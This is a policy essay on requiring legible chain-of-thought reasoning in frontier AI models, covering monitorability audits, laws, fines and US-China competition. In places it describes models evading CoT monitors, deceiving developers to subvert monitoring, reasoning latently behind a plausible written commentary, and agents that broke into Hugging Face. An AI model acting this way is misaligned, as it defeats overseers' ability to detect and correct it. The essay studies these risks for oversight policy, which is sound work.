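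The third reason is that raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. This is a good reason not to publish the reasoning, but a weak reason to withhold it from a few vetted auditors.

The public may see very little of the evidence, even when auditors see all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but a report on a new architecture would raise the same concern. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a mandate, the regulator should receive the full findings as well.

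Who pays the auditor also matters. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and office space from OpenAI, but no other payment.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is the strongest, and it applies to every voluntary arrangement. METR's willingness to disclose its own compromises counts in its favour, but an auditor is poorly placed to report a breach if the lab can dismiss it.

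### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor visits a lab that says it complies with all four sample rules. The lab reports a depth of 1.2 times the reference model's. It doesn't grade what the CoT contains, but it penalises long reasoning to save money. The auditor chooses the test problems and reads the raw text on the lab's machines. All the figures below, including the pass marks, are invented.

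| Check | What the auditor requests | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Depth figure and eight staff interviews | At most 2 times the reference depth | 1.2 times, and no one disputes it |
| Need | 200 hard problems, with and without written reasoning | Accuracy falls by at least 40 points without it | Falls from 80% to 25% |
| Legibility | Reasoning from 200 short tasks and 100 long ones | Average of 3, with no task type below 2.5 | 3.2 overall, but 2.2 on long tasks |
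| Faithfulness | 400 questions with a hint added | Reasoning mentions the hint in 75% of cases where it changed the answer | 96 of 120, or 80% |
| Faithfulness | The hard problems again, with the reasoning reworded | Accuracy falls by at most 3 points | Falls by 2 points |
| Detection | 153 sabotage attempts and 500 honest tasks | At most 3 misses and 5 false alarms | 3 misses and 4 false alarms |
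| Added value | The same attempts, with actions only | Reasoning adds at least 10 points | 98% with reasoning, 75% without |

The sample outcome rule requires the monitor to catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts, which determines how many attempts the auditor needs. Catching 97 out of 100 isn't enough, because a monitor with a true rate of just 95% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the auditor needs 59 attempts without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With three misses, the auditor needs 153 attempts.

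The lab fails on legibility, although its average looks good. The 200 short tasks averaged 3.7 and the 100 long ones 2.2, for an overall average of 3.2. If the lab had reported only the overall average, nobody would have noticed the problem with long tasks, which give an agent the most opportunity to do harm.

This result triggers a deeper check. The auditor asks for copies of the model saved during training, runs the long tasks on each and compares the scores with the lab's record of what it rewarded. Suppose the score was 3.1 before the lab began to penalise long reasoning and fell steadily afterwards. The lab hasn't broken the training clause, which covers only content, but it now knows to change that penalty. The auditor also repeats the faithfulness and detection tests on long tasks alone, in case including short tasks had hidden a weakness in those results too.

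If an engineer disputed the depth figure, the auditor would instead ask to inspect the design. If accuracy hardly fell without written reasoning, the auditor would run the heavier stress tests, because the model could be doing a lot of planning that it doesn't write down.

### What no test can establish yet

An auditor can test only the models it knows about. If a lab hid a prototype that reasons in latent space, every result in the audit could still be correct. Interviews and whistleblowing are the main protection against hidden models, so a mandate needs to protect employees who report an undisclosed model as well as those who report a false result.

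A good detection score also shows only that the model didn't evade the monitor under the conditions the auditor chose. The model may not have used its full ability to evade the monitor because the conditions looked like a test. Records of real use help with this problem, but they contain an unknown number of failures that no monitor detected.

Comparing labs is even harder. When OpenAI compared its models with other companies' in 2025, it could include only three that showed their full reasoning, one of them a small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. METR saw raw reasoning from four leading companies in the same few weeks, but it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that the software around a model also affects how well an agent performs. Two labs with equally readable models could therefore get different scores.

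Davies and Bearman deliberately let each lab choose its own tests. This lets labs adopt better methods as they appear and gives them no fixed target to train for. But Davies and Bearman also name the lack of standard tests as a main obstacle to comparing labs, and their approach doesn't remove it. The Frontier Model Forum calls for standard evaluations in its issue brief, though it leaves the industry to develop them.

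A mandate could require a small common set of tests and let labs add their own. OpenAI has already released most of its monitorability tests and the code for its main score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Any lab can now train on the released questions, so an auditor would have to write new ones in the same format and keep them private.

The auditor should also run the common tests twice, once with the lab's own monitor and once with an outside monitor used at every lab. The lab's own monitor would show how well that lab can oversee its models, but a better monitor could let one lab pass with less readable reasoning than another lab that fails. The outside monitor would show whose reasoning is easier to read. Without that result, a lab deciding whether to keep its reasoning readable can't tell whether its rivals are still doing so.

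## Choosing the legal instrument and the penalty

An auditor who finds that a model's reasoning has become hard to read can't make the lab fix it unless a law requires it to. The main frontier AI laws passed by the European Union and three American states mostly require developers to report on their models' risks. A lab could switch entirely to latent reasoning and still comply with all of them, provided it reported the change where required and could justify the risk.

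### What the laws already passed require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention reasoning. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail, and a developer can follow it to show that it complies. A developer that doesn't sign the code must satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

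Several measures in the code bear on readable reasoning.

| Measure | The developer's duty | Effect on a lab that switches to latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Give outside evaluators the chains of thought of its most capable models, "if available" | It has nothing to hand over |
| 4.2 | Go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable | It applies criteria it wrote itself |
| 5.1 | Adopt suitable safety measures, of which insight into the chain of thought is one example | It can choose others |
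| 7.1 and 10.1 | Describe the design in outline, and in detail if the EU's AI Office asks | It must reveal the design to the Office |
| 7.5 | Report material changes, such as a more efficient design or less legible reasoning | It must report the switch |

Legibility appears in measure 7.5 only as an example of what a report might contain. The AI Office receives the report almost unredacted, but the public gets at most a summary with the commercial secrets removed, so rival labs can't use these filings to check on each other.

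The Act also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the Act may not have covered it.

The Commission can also demand any information it needs to judge compliance, under Article 91. Under Article 93, it can request safety measures if its own evaluation of a model raises serious concern, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments in talks before such a request, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

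Binding commitments are the closest equivalent in current law to a mandate for readable reasoning. OpenAI has not put a number on its limit for the loss of monitoring. If it offered the Commission a number, the Commission could enforce that limit without new legislation. But the commitment would bind only OpenAI, so the Commission would have to negotiate with all the leading labs at once to avoid putting the first one to agree at a disadvantage.

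California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. FPF's *California's SB 53* adds that the law protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. They must report, for example, a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But developers can only report deception they detect, and SB 53 doesn't require them to preserve the reasoning that would help them detect it.

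*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if a lab named a monitorability score at which it would withhold a model, that limit would be enforceable. A vague promise would commit the lab to much less, which gives labs a reason to stay vague. The legislature describes the law's aim as "more transparency" and accepts that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, as the law firm MoFo (2025) notes. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

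New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

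### What the pending bills would add

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause third parties. Most of that act would not take effect for 18 months.

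A regulator with such powers could block a model because its reasoning was unreadable. But if the statute left that decision to the regulator's discretion, a new administration or a determined lobbying campaign could change the policy without a vote. A legislator who wants readable reasoning should write the requirement into the bill.

Two narrower proposals would supply some of the evidence a mandate needs. A US Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. This requirement may not survive, because the House version of the bill lacks it and the session ends on January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to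 require independent AI evals*).

### Promises between labs

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would base the choice between voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements on the size of the monitorability tax. The rough estimate so far is that latent reasoning could save a lab $21 to $33 of every $100 it spends on serving its models. If we assume that serving takes 40% of the lab's revenue, that would be 8.4% to 13.2% of revenue a year. A lab probably won't keep a promise that carries no penalty when breaking it would save that much.

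Some steps are worthwhile whatever the tax turns out to be. Delaney and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results with each model, as OpenAI did for Astra, and governments to set up the means of verification before they need them. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of designs, in case efforts to keep the current ones fail. A legislature could fund the verification work and the outside research now, even if it hasn't settled on a rule.

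Labs that agreed with each other to avoid latent reasoning would also take a legal risk. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times the loss. An agreement not to use a cheaper method of production would tend to keep prices up, whatever its purpose. Safety is a weak defence, and the Supreme Court rejected it in a similar case in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to restrain trade on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

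European precedents could be used for or against an agreement among AI labs. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Cleaner exhaust would have helped the public, though, while the technology the labs would be holding back might harm it. A closer parallel is the Commission's 1999 approval of an agreement among Europe's washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. Buyers lost the cheapest machines, but the Commission accepted that the reductions in electricity use and pollution were worth more.

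The labs could reduce the risk by agreeing only on how to measure monitorability and letting each company set and publish its own limit. They could also jointly ask a legislature to impose a common limit, since American law generally protects joint lobbying. Hubinger's idea of a joint statement that later becomes law would be safest as a request to a legislature. Once a statute required readable reasoning, the labs would no longer need an agreement among themselves.

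### Disclosure and approval

In the repeated game, labs sometimes complied without any penalty, because each feared that the others would copy a breach as soon as they discovered it. A disclosure duty could help by ensuring that rivals learn of a breach within six months. Under SB 53, though, a developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes. It must describe and justify each redaction and, under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, keep the unredacted text for five years. A new architecture is an obvious trade secret, so rivals might learn only that the lab had redacted something. Redwood Research's depth ratio, which an outside evaluator can confirm without publishing the design, would be more useful than a fuller description that the lab could redact.

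Approval before release holds up better under competition, because a lab can't sell the cheaper design until an inspector has seen it. The regulator also doesn't have to prove a breach while the lab keeps profiting. If the evidence is incomplete, the model stays off the market, so the lab has a strong reason to supply what is missing. Regulators exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in much the same way, by refusing to approve the next year's cars.

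Requiring approval before release would also leave a gap, because a lab can use a model internally for months without releasing it. A licence would therefore have to cover large training runs and internal agents as well as sales, which would make it more intrusive and harder to pass. The pressure to ship that the critic of Hubinger's proposal described would also affect licensing, although approving the design at the prototype stage would reduce that pressure.

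### Buying only readable models

A government can require readable reasoning in the models it buys without regulating anyone else. Such a condition is easier to adopt than a licence, and it would create a market for auditors. US federal agencies already do something similar for encryption, buying products that have passed a standard test.

The condition is too weak on its own. Suppose government contracts bring in 5% of a lab's revenue. Each dollar of lost sales costs the lab only 60 cents, because it no longer spends the other 40 serving those customers. Losing all its government work would cost it 3% of revenue a year, well below the 8.4% to 13.2% it could save. The lab could also keep one readable model for the government and sell a latent reasoner to everyone else. To prevent this, the condition would have to apply to every model the supplier trains, and preferably to government contractors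 too.

### Suing after the harm

Liability lets people harmed by a model sue the lab behind it. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that models shouldn't be made more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. The Hugging Face investigation helps explain why. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR could not put new questions to the main model involved, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either. Henry also found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's internal numbers. The investigators had to rely mostly on the text the agents left behind, and a court would have had to do the same.

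In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A transcript in which an agent discusses breaking into another company is excellent evidence of that if a monitor could have flagged it. A developer that expects to be sued might therefore prefer a model that leaves no such transcript. Stronger liability could push developers away from readable reasoning unless the law also made missing records count against them.

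One remedy is to require labs to keep the reasoning of their agents for a fixed time. The EU code requires signatories to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't require a model to write any reasoning. Another remedy is to presume that the developer was at fault if it can't produce a readable record of what its agent did. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, contains a milder version. A court can presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove. The directive protects only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use it.

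American law offers victims less. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that liability could restrain AI companies, but only if the law changes in three ways. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds fundamental gaps in the law, especially for model developers. Labs give less weight to lawsuits that are far off, so even a much better liability law would be most useful as a supplement that pays victims and gives insurers a reason to ask about monitoring.

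### The danger of freezing one technique

One objection to the strictest instruments is that a mandate would lock in today's method of oversight. If researchers learned to read a model's internal numbers as easily as its text, a law that required text would make every model more expensive without protecting anyone. A mandate might also block good uses of training on the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum says that process supervision, in which developers reward a model for each sound step, could turn out to be worth some loss of monitorability.

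The Forum prefers designs that need written text for long reasoning, but only "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Until then, it counts the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent designs. A mandate can respect the Forum's advice against publishing raw reasoning by requiring that it go only to auditors and the regulator.

European law leaves room for better methods too. The Code of Practice recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A drafter could turn the same principle into an exception with a test attached:

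> A developer may exceed the limit on opaque serial depth if approved auditors using the developer's other monitoring tools find and correctly explain at least as many planted faults as auditors who read the reference model's chain of thought.

The developer has to produce the evidence, and the standard is what readable reasoning achieves in practice. That standard would fall if the text became less informative as models improved, so the regulator should also keep a minimum score. Today few labs could use the exception for an agent that works for days. Henry quotes a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours".

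The freezing objection is much weaker against a rule with an exception like this. It is strongest against a plain architecture rule that only a legislature can amend. Process supervision would need its own exception to the training rule, perhaps limited to experiments that the developer reports in advance.

### What a 3% fine is worth

Even a well-drafted mandate will fail if breaking it is cheaper than obeying it. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for deliberate or negligent breaches, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a future EU rule required readable reasoning and carried the same maximum fine.

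Take a lab with steady revenue of $100 a year that spends $40 on serving its models. The largest fine is $3. The lab gets this back within a year if breaking the rule cuts its serving costs by:

fine as a share of revenue ÷ serving costs as a share of revenue = 3% ÷ 40% = 7.5%

The figure would be 15% if serving took 20% of revenue and 5% if it took 60%. All of these figures are below the estimated saving of 21% to 33%. At 40%, the lab saves $8.40 to $13.20 a year and recovers the fine in roughly three to four months. Even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine every year, the lab would be better off paying it.

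For a fast-growing lab, the fine is even smaller relative to current revenue, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If revenue has tripled since then, 3% of last year's turnover is 1% of this year's, and a 2.5% cut in serving costs would cover it. The present formula would mainly deter small developers, the labs that matter least. A company with a turnover of €50 million could save €4.2 million to €6.6 million a year on the same assumptions, so the €15 million maximum would cancel at least two years of savings.

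The compliance condition from the repeated game gives the fine needed to deter violations. The table assumes that rivals keep complying, that the offender stops violating the mandate when it pays the fine, and that it values money six months away at 90% of money now. The table counts only the saving on serving costs.

| Time from breach to payment | Smallest fine that deters, if serving costs fall 21% | Smallest fine that deters, if they fall 33% |
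|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.7% of annual revenue | 7.3% |
| 1 year | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| 18 months | 15.6% | 24.5% |
| 2 years | 22.0% | 34.6% |
| 3 years | 37.0% | 58.2% |

Each figure is what the lab has saved plus interest of about 11% per half-year. For example, a lab that saves $4.20 every half-year saves $16.80 over two years, and interest raises this to $22.

A maximum fine of 3% is too low in every row. The EU's ceiling for cartels, 10% of turnover, would be enough if the lab paid within six months, or within a year at the lower estimate. But that period continues after detection, because the Commission must send the lab its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine. If the regulator had only an even chance of winning, the necessary fine would at least double.

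These figures depend on savings measured on small models. They leave out the lab's losses from understanding its own models less well, and any customers it wins with a faster or more capable product. Counting those customers would raise the fine. A statute could avoid guessing by tying the penalty to the lab's gain. The regulator would estimate the saving from the lab's serving records, add interest and multiply the result to allow for the chance that the lab escapes detection. The percentage of turnover would then be a minimum instead of a maximum.

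A lab might also lie about its design, and penalties for individuals would help deter that. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, American executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. If a named executive had to sign the depth figure under a similar penalty, the company's savings would matter much less to the person deciding whether to falsify it.

### What losing a market is worth

Exclusion from a market can cost far more than a fine. With serving costs at 40% of revenue, losing a market that provides 20% of sales costs the lab 12% of its total revenue a year. Against that it could set the savings from latent reasoning in its remaining markets. A lab would rather comply than leave when:

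share of revenue lost > saving ÷ (60% + saving)

If the saving were 8.4% or 13.2% of total revenue, the market would have to provide more than about 12% or 18% of the lab's sales, respectively, to deter it. If Zou and colleagues' larger claims of a 38% to 44% cut in serving costs held at the frontier, the threshold would be 20% to 23%. The EU or the United States could probably deter a lab that earned a large part of its income there, but a single small country or state could not. The calculation assumes that the lab can't sell a readable model in that market and a latent one everywhere else.

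A ban would normally end when the lab went back to readable reasoning. Six months without a market worth 20% of revenue would cost the lab 6% of annual revenue, twice the maximum fine. By the figures in the table, that would be enough to deter a breach at the lower estimate of savings if the ban started within six months of the breach. Six months without a market worth 60% of revenue would cost 18%, enough to deter a breach that lasted 18 months at the lower estimate or a year at the higher one. The lab would lose more if customers moved to a rival during the ban and stayed there.

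The AI Act's version of this sanction is weaker than it looks. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer withdraw its model, and Article 101 punishes refusal with the same fine of up to 3%. A mandate should make the withdrawal take effect without the developer's cooperation, for instance by forbidding cloud companies and business customers to run a model that has lost its approval.

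A ban would be far too harsh for a lab that graded some reasoning by accident and reported it promptly. For breaches that a lab admits but is slow to fix, a daily penalty would work better, provided it exceeded the daily saving from the breach, which is 8.4% to 13.2% of daily revenue on the figures used here. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate. The 5% of daily turnover that the EU can charge large online platforms under its Digital Markets Act would be too little.

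## Holding the rule between rival nations and open models

A fine or a market ban works only on a lab that earns money in the country imposing it. A Chinese lab with few foreign customers, or one that gives its models away, could ignore an American or European mandate. American labs would then complain that keeping their reasoning readable held them back while their rivals caught up. The strength of that complaint depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they want to give up readable reasoning.

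### How far behind Chinese labs are

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Recent reports disagree on whether China is catching up with the US in AI. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. A month later Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, as labs struggle with export controls and a crackdown on copying. Both could be right, because a few points on a benchmark can take months to gain. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, with scores that seemed to put it level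 with the American frontier, but the commentator scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a closer look at the benchmarks doesn't support this.

Chinese labs also have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Labs with so few chips have a strong reason to try any design that uses fewer of them.

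### What they are building

So far, the best-known Chinese models reason in text. Kimi-K3 does, and so did the DeepSeek model that made Chinese AI famous in early 2025. There is little public evidence on how easy their reasoning is to monitor, but anyone with enough chips could find out for the models with public weights by running the tests OpenAI has released.

Chinese researchers are also publishing work on looped designs. *SMELT* (2026), by a team from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other groups, tests whether looping helps without extra resources. It compares looped and ordinary versions of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many small sub-networks. The two versions have nearly the same computing per token, total size and memory for earlier text.

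In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, and the looped one runs the middle six twice, for a total of 18. To offset the extra computation, the researchers cut the width of the layers from 1,280 numbers per token to 1,056. They restored the lost capacity by raising the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288. Across the whole study, looped models matched the ordinary ones with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation. Looping twice worked better than looping three or four times.

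That result should reassure someone drafting the rule. Running 18 layers instead of 12 raises opaque serial depth by about half, so the sample ceiling of twice the reference depth would allow it. However, the largest models in the study had 54 billion parameters, and more loops might be useful in larger ones.

At least one Chinese developer has already released a looped model. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small one for agents and says larger ones will follow. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that when other researchers ran the model on an Apple computer, looping doubled the peak memory its attention layers needed, which left too little for the long written reasoning that agent tasks require. On small machines, looping can therefore limit readable reasoning even if the developer never meant to replace it.

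American companies are interested in looped models for the same reasons. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) at Meta report in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* that a looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests, with the same training computation. The price of chips pushes companies in both countries toward looping, so a rule aimed only at Chinese models would miss the American ones.

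### Why publishing the reasoning would backfire

Readable reasoning can help labs in rival nations copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The reasoning shows how the model reached its answers, which is expensive to develop independently. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls reasoning text a "prime target". Labs usually show users only a summary of it. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to explain the reasoning behind its answers.

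Just Security reports that Anthropic found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each to pass as a busy customer. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese researchers write openly about targeting Western models' chains of thought.

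In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, CyberScoop reports. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They object to the false accounts and the attempts to get past the labs' controls, including attempts to extract reasoning.

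A law that made labs publish raw reasoning would give it free to anyone trying to copy their models. This would hurt American labs more than Chinese ones, because anyone can already run a Chinese model with public weights and read its reasoning, and a copier has more to learn from a stronger model.

Letting only qualified inspectors read the text, on the lab's own machines, avoids most of this risk. The example audit of a lab used about 1,750 transcripts, while the three Chinese companies collected about 9,000 times as many exchanges. But raw reasoning is worth more per page than a summary, so even a small leak would matter.

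Good security also protects the mandate, because every leak of written reasoning gives labs another reason to switch to latent reasoning, which leaves rivals no text to steal. But a model trained on another model's written reasoning learns to reason in writing, which may be helping to keep Chinese models readable. That influence would fade if American models stopped reasoning in text.

### Models that anyone can change

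Open weights make part of an inspector's job easy. Redwood Research could estimate the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without asking DeepSeek for access. An inspector can also run an open-weight model on any test and read all its reasoning. But the weights don't show what the developer rewarded during training, so enforcing a rule about training would still require the developer's records.

After an open model is released, its developer can't stop others from removing or hiding its legible reasoning. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could regulate AI at the point of use, points out that someone who retrains a model can train it away from legible reasoning. Someone who runs it can also turn off the display of reasoning. Holding DeepSeek responsible for every altered copy of its models would be unenforceable, but a mandate that ignored the copies would be easy to avoid.

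A drafter could instead make each company answer for what it controls. The developer would answer for the model it releases, and anyone who retrains it would count as the developer of the new version. Companies that run models for customers would have their own duty:

> A company that runs a general-purpose model for others shall ensure that an approved monitor can read the model's chain of thought, whoever trained or modified the model.

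Cloud companies already add their own checks to other companies' models. Ansari notes that Google's cloud service scans images sent to Anthropic's models for child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. For some of the most capable models, it also keeps prompts and responses for 60 days. A host could run a chain-of-thought monitor in the same way and refuse to serve a model that writes nothing for the monitor to read.

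This wouldn't cover a model running on the user's own machines. That gap is tolerable for a hobbyist with a small model, but not for a company that runs thousands of agents in its own data centre. The duty should therefore also cover anyone whose own use exceeds a set amount of computing. Ansari warns that open models are getting closer to the frontier, so use that no host sees will become more dangerous.

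### Checking another country's models

Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI in use against 12 kinds of adversary. The adversary can be a developer, a host, a user or someone who retrains the model, with low, medium or high resources. CoT monitoring counts as "currently deployable" because companies already show reasoning in some form. Yet Ansari considers it adequate against only two of the 12, users with low resources and users with medium resources. He rates it partly effective against five and inadequate against the other five.

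None of the 20 methods is adequate against a host with the resources of a state. Three offer partial protection: secure hardware that certifies which model is running, cryptographic signatures on reasoning and tool use, and limits on how much a customer can use a service. The other 17 fail, most of them because they rely on the host's cooperation, and a state can run models on its own equipment. The rest fail because no company offers them yet or because they rest on reports a host could falsify.

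These ratings are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the methods and agreed on five, but rated CoT monitoring as slightly less ready. Nobody independently checked the ratings of how well the methods hold up against adversaries. But the main finding doesn't depend on small differences in the ratings, because a government that wants to hide a model can keep it off any platform that foreigners can see.

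Ansari also distinguishes access to a reasoning trace from evidence that the trace is faithful. In a dispute between states, people could easily mistake technical proof of one for proof of the other.

| Evidence one state gives another | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reasoning text | The text came from the service and nobody altered it | That the text reflects the computation |
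| A certificate from secure hardware | Which model ran | That its reasoning is worth reading |
| Faithfulness tests | That changing the text changes the result as expected | That there are no other, hidden models |

A state could hand over thousands of genuine, signed transcripts from a model that did its real thinking in latent space and wrote a plausible commentary alongside. To expose this, inspectors would have to alter the text and run the model again, so they would need access to the model as well as the transcripts.

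Neither the United States nor China would let the other's staff work inside its leading labs, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. A more realistic plan is for each side to send test questions, have the other's model answer them inside certified hardware, and receive only the scores. Ansari expects that within two to three years, regulators could require this kind of certification for running models. Certification wouldn't fully protect against a state, which might compromise the keys that make the certificates trustworthy. Finding undeclared models would require other methods, such as tracking chips.

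Ansari thinks CoT monitoring suits voluntary agreements between companies better than laws or treaties, because companies show their models' reasoning so differently. OpenAI gives customers summaries, while Anthropic lets them choose between several displays. This is a good argument against a rule about what customers see, but a much weaker one against a rule about what inspectors see, since every lab whose models reason in text has the raw reasoning.

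### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After a summit in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement but used the usual term for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits in the dialogue, and they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

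Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it and that the United States had tightened limits on chip exports shortly before the meeting. The US government also said that both leaders want humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work.

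None of these announced commitments mentions readable reasoning, which would be most useful for the incident channel. If Chinese agents broke into an American company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington would ask whether anyone had ordered the attack. Beijing could answer much more convincingly with the agents' reasoning than with a log of their actions. As a modest next step, both countries could require their labs to preserve the reasoning of any agent involved in a cross-border incident. This wouldn't restrict how labs design their models or require foreign inspectors.

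### Does going first give away the lead?

The case against a unilateral rule is that it would slow the country that adopts it and no one else. Ansari puts the fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability at roughly threefold a year on the hardest benchmarks. That allows a rough conversion of lost savings into lost time:

months lost = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − saving)) ÷ ln 3

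The table applies this to the savings from looping the middle layers twice and to the earlier estimates for latent reasoning. It assumes each saving would apply to all of a lab's computing.

| Design given up | Saving | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers looped twice | 6.8% to 18.0% | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Latent reasoning, lower estimate | 21% to 33% | 2.6 to 4.4 |
| Latent reasoning, HybridAgent's claim | 38% to 44% | 5.2 to 6.3 |

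The sample ceiling allows the first design, so labs would give up nothing there. Giving up latent reasoning wouldn't erase an average lead of seven months, but at the higher figures it would erase the smallest lead on record, four months. These savings come from small models, and the lead would shrink this much only if Chinese labs adopted latent reasoning successfully while American labs did without it. American labs could also offset a 33% saving by using about 49% more computing, which is expensive but small compared with their existing advantage.

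Part of the delay would reach China too. In a December post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They separate what Chinese labs develop themselves from what those labs get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. If half of Chinese progress came from American models, a four-month delay in the United States would delay Chinese labs by about two months, so the American lead would shrink by only two months. The half is an assumption, as nobody knows the real share. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, also expects slower progress at the American frontier to slow open models elsewhere, but notes that American labs use techniques that Chinese labs invented.

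Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy, which depends on catching up in chip production and using AI across the economy. If that is right, a lead of a few months in frontier AI matters less than chips, and a readability rule wouldn't affect chip production.

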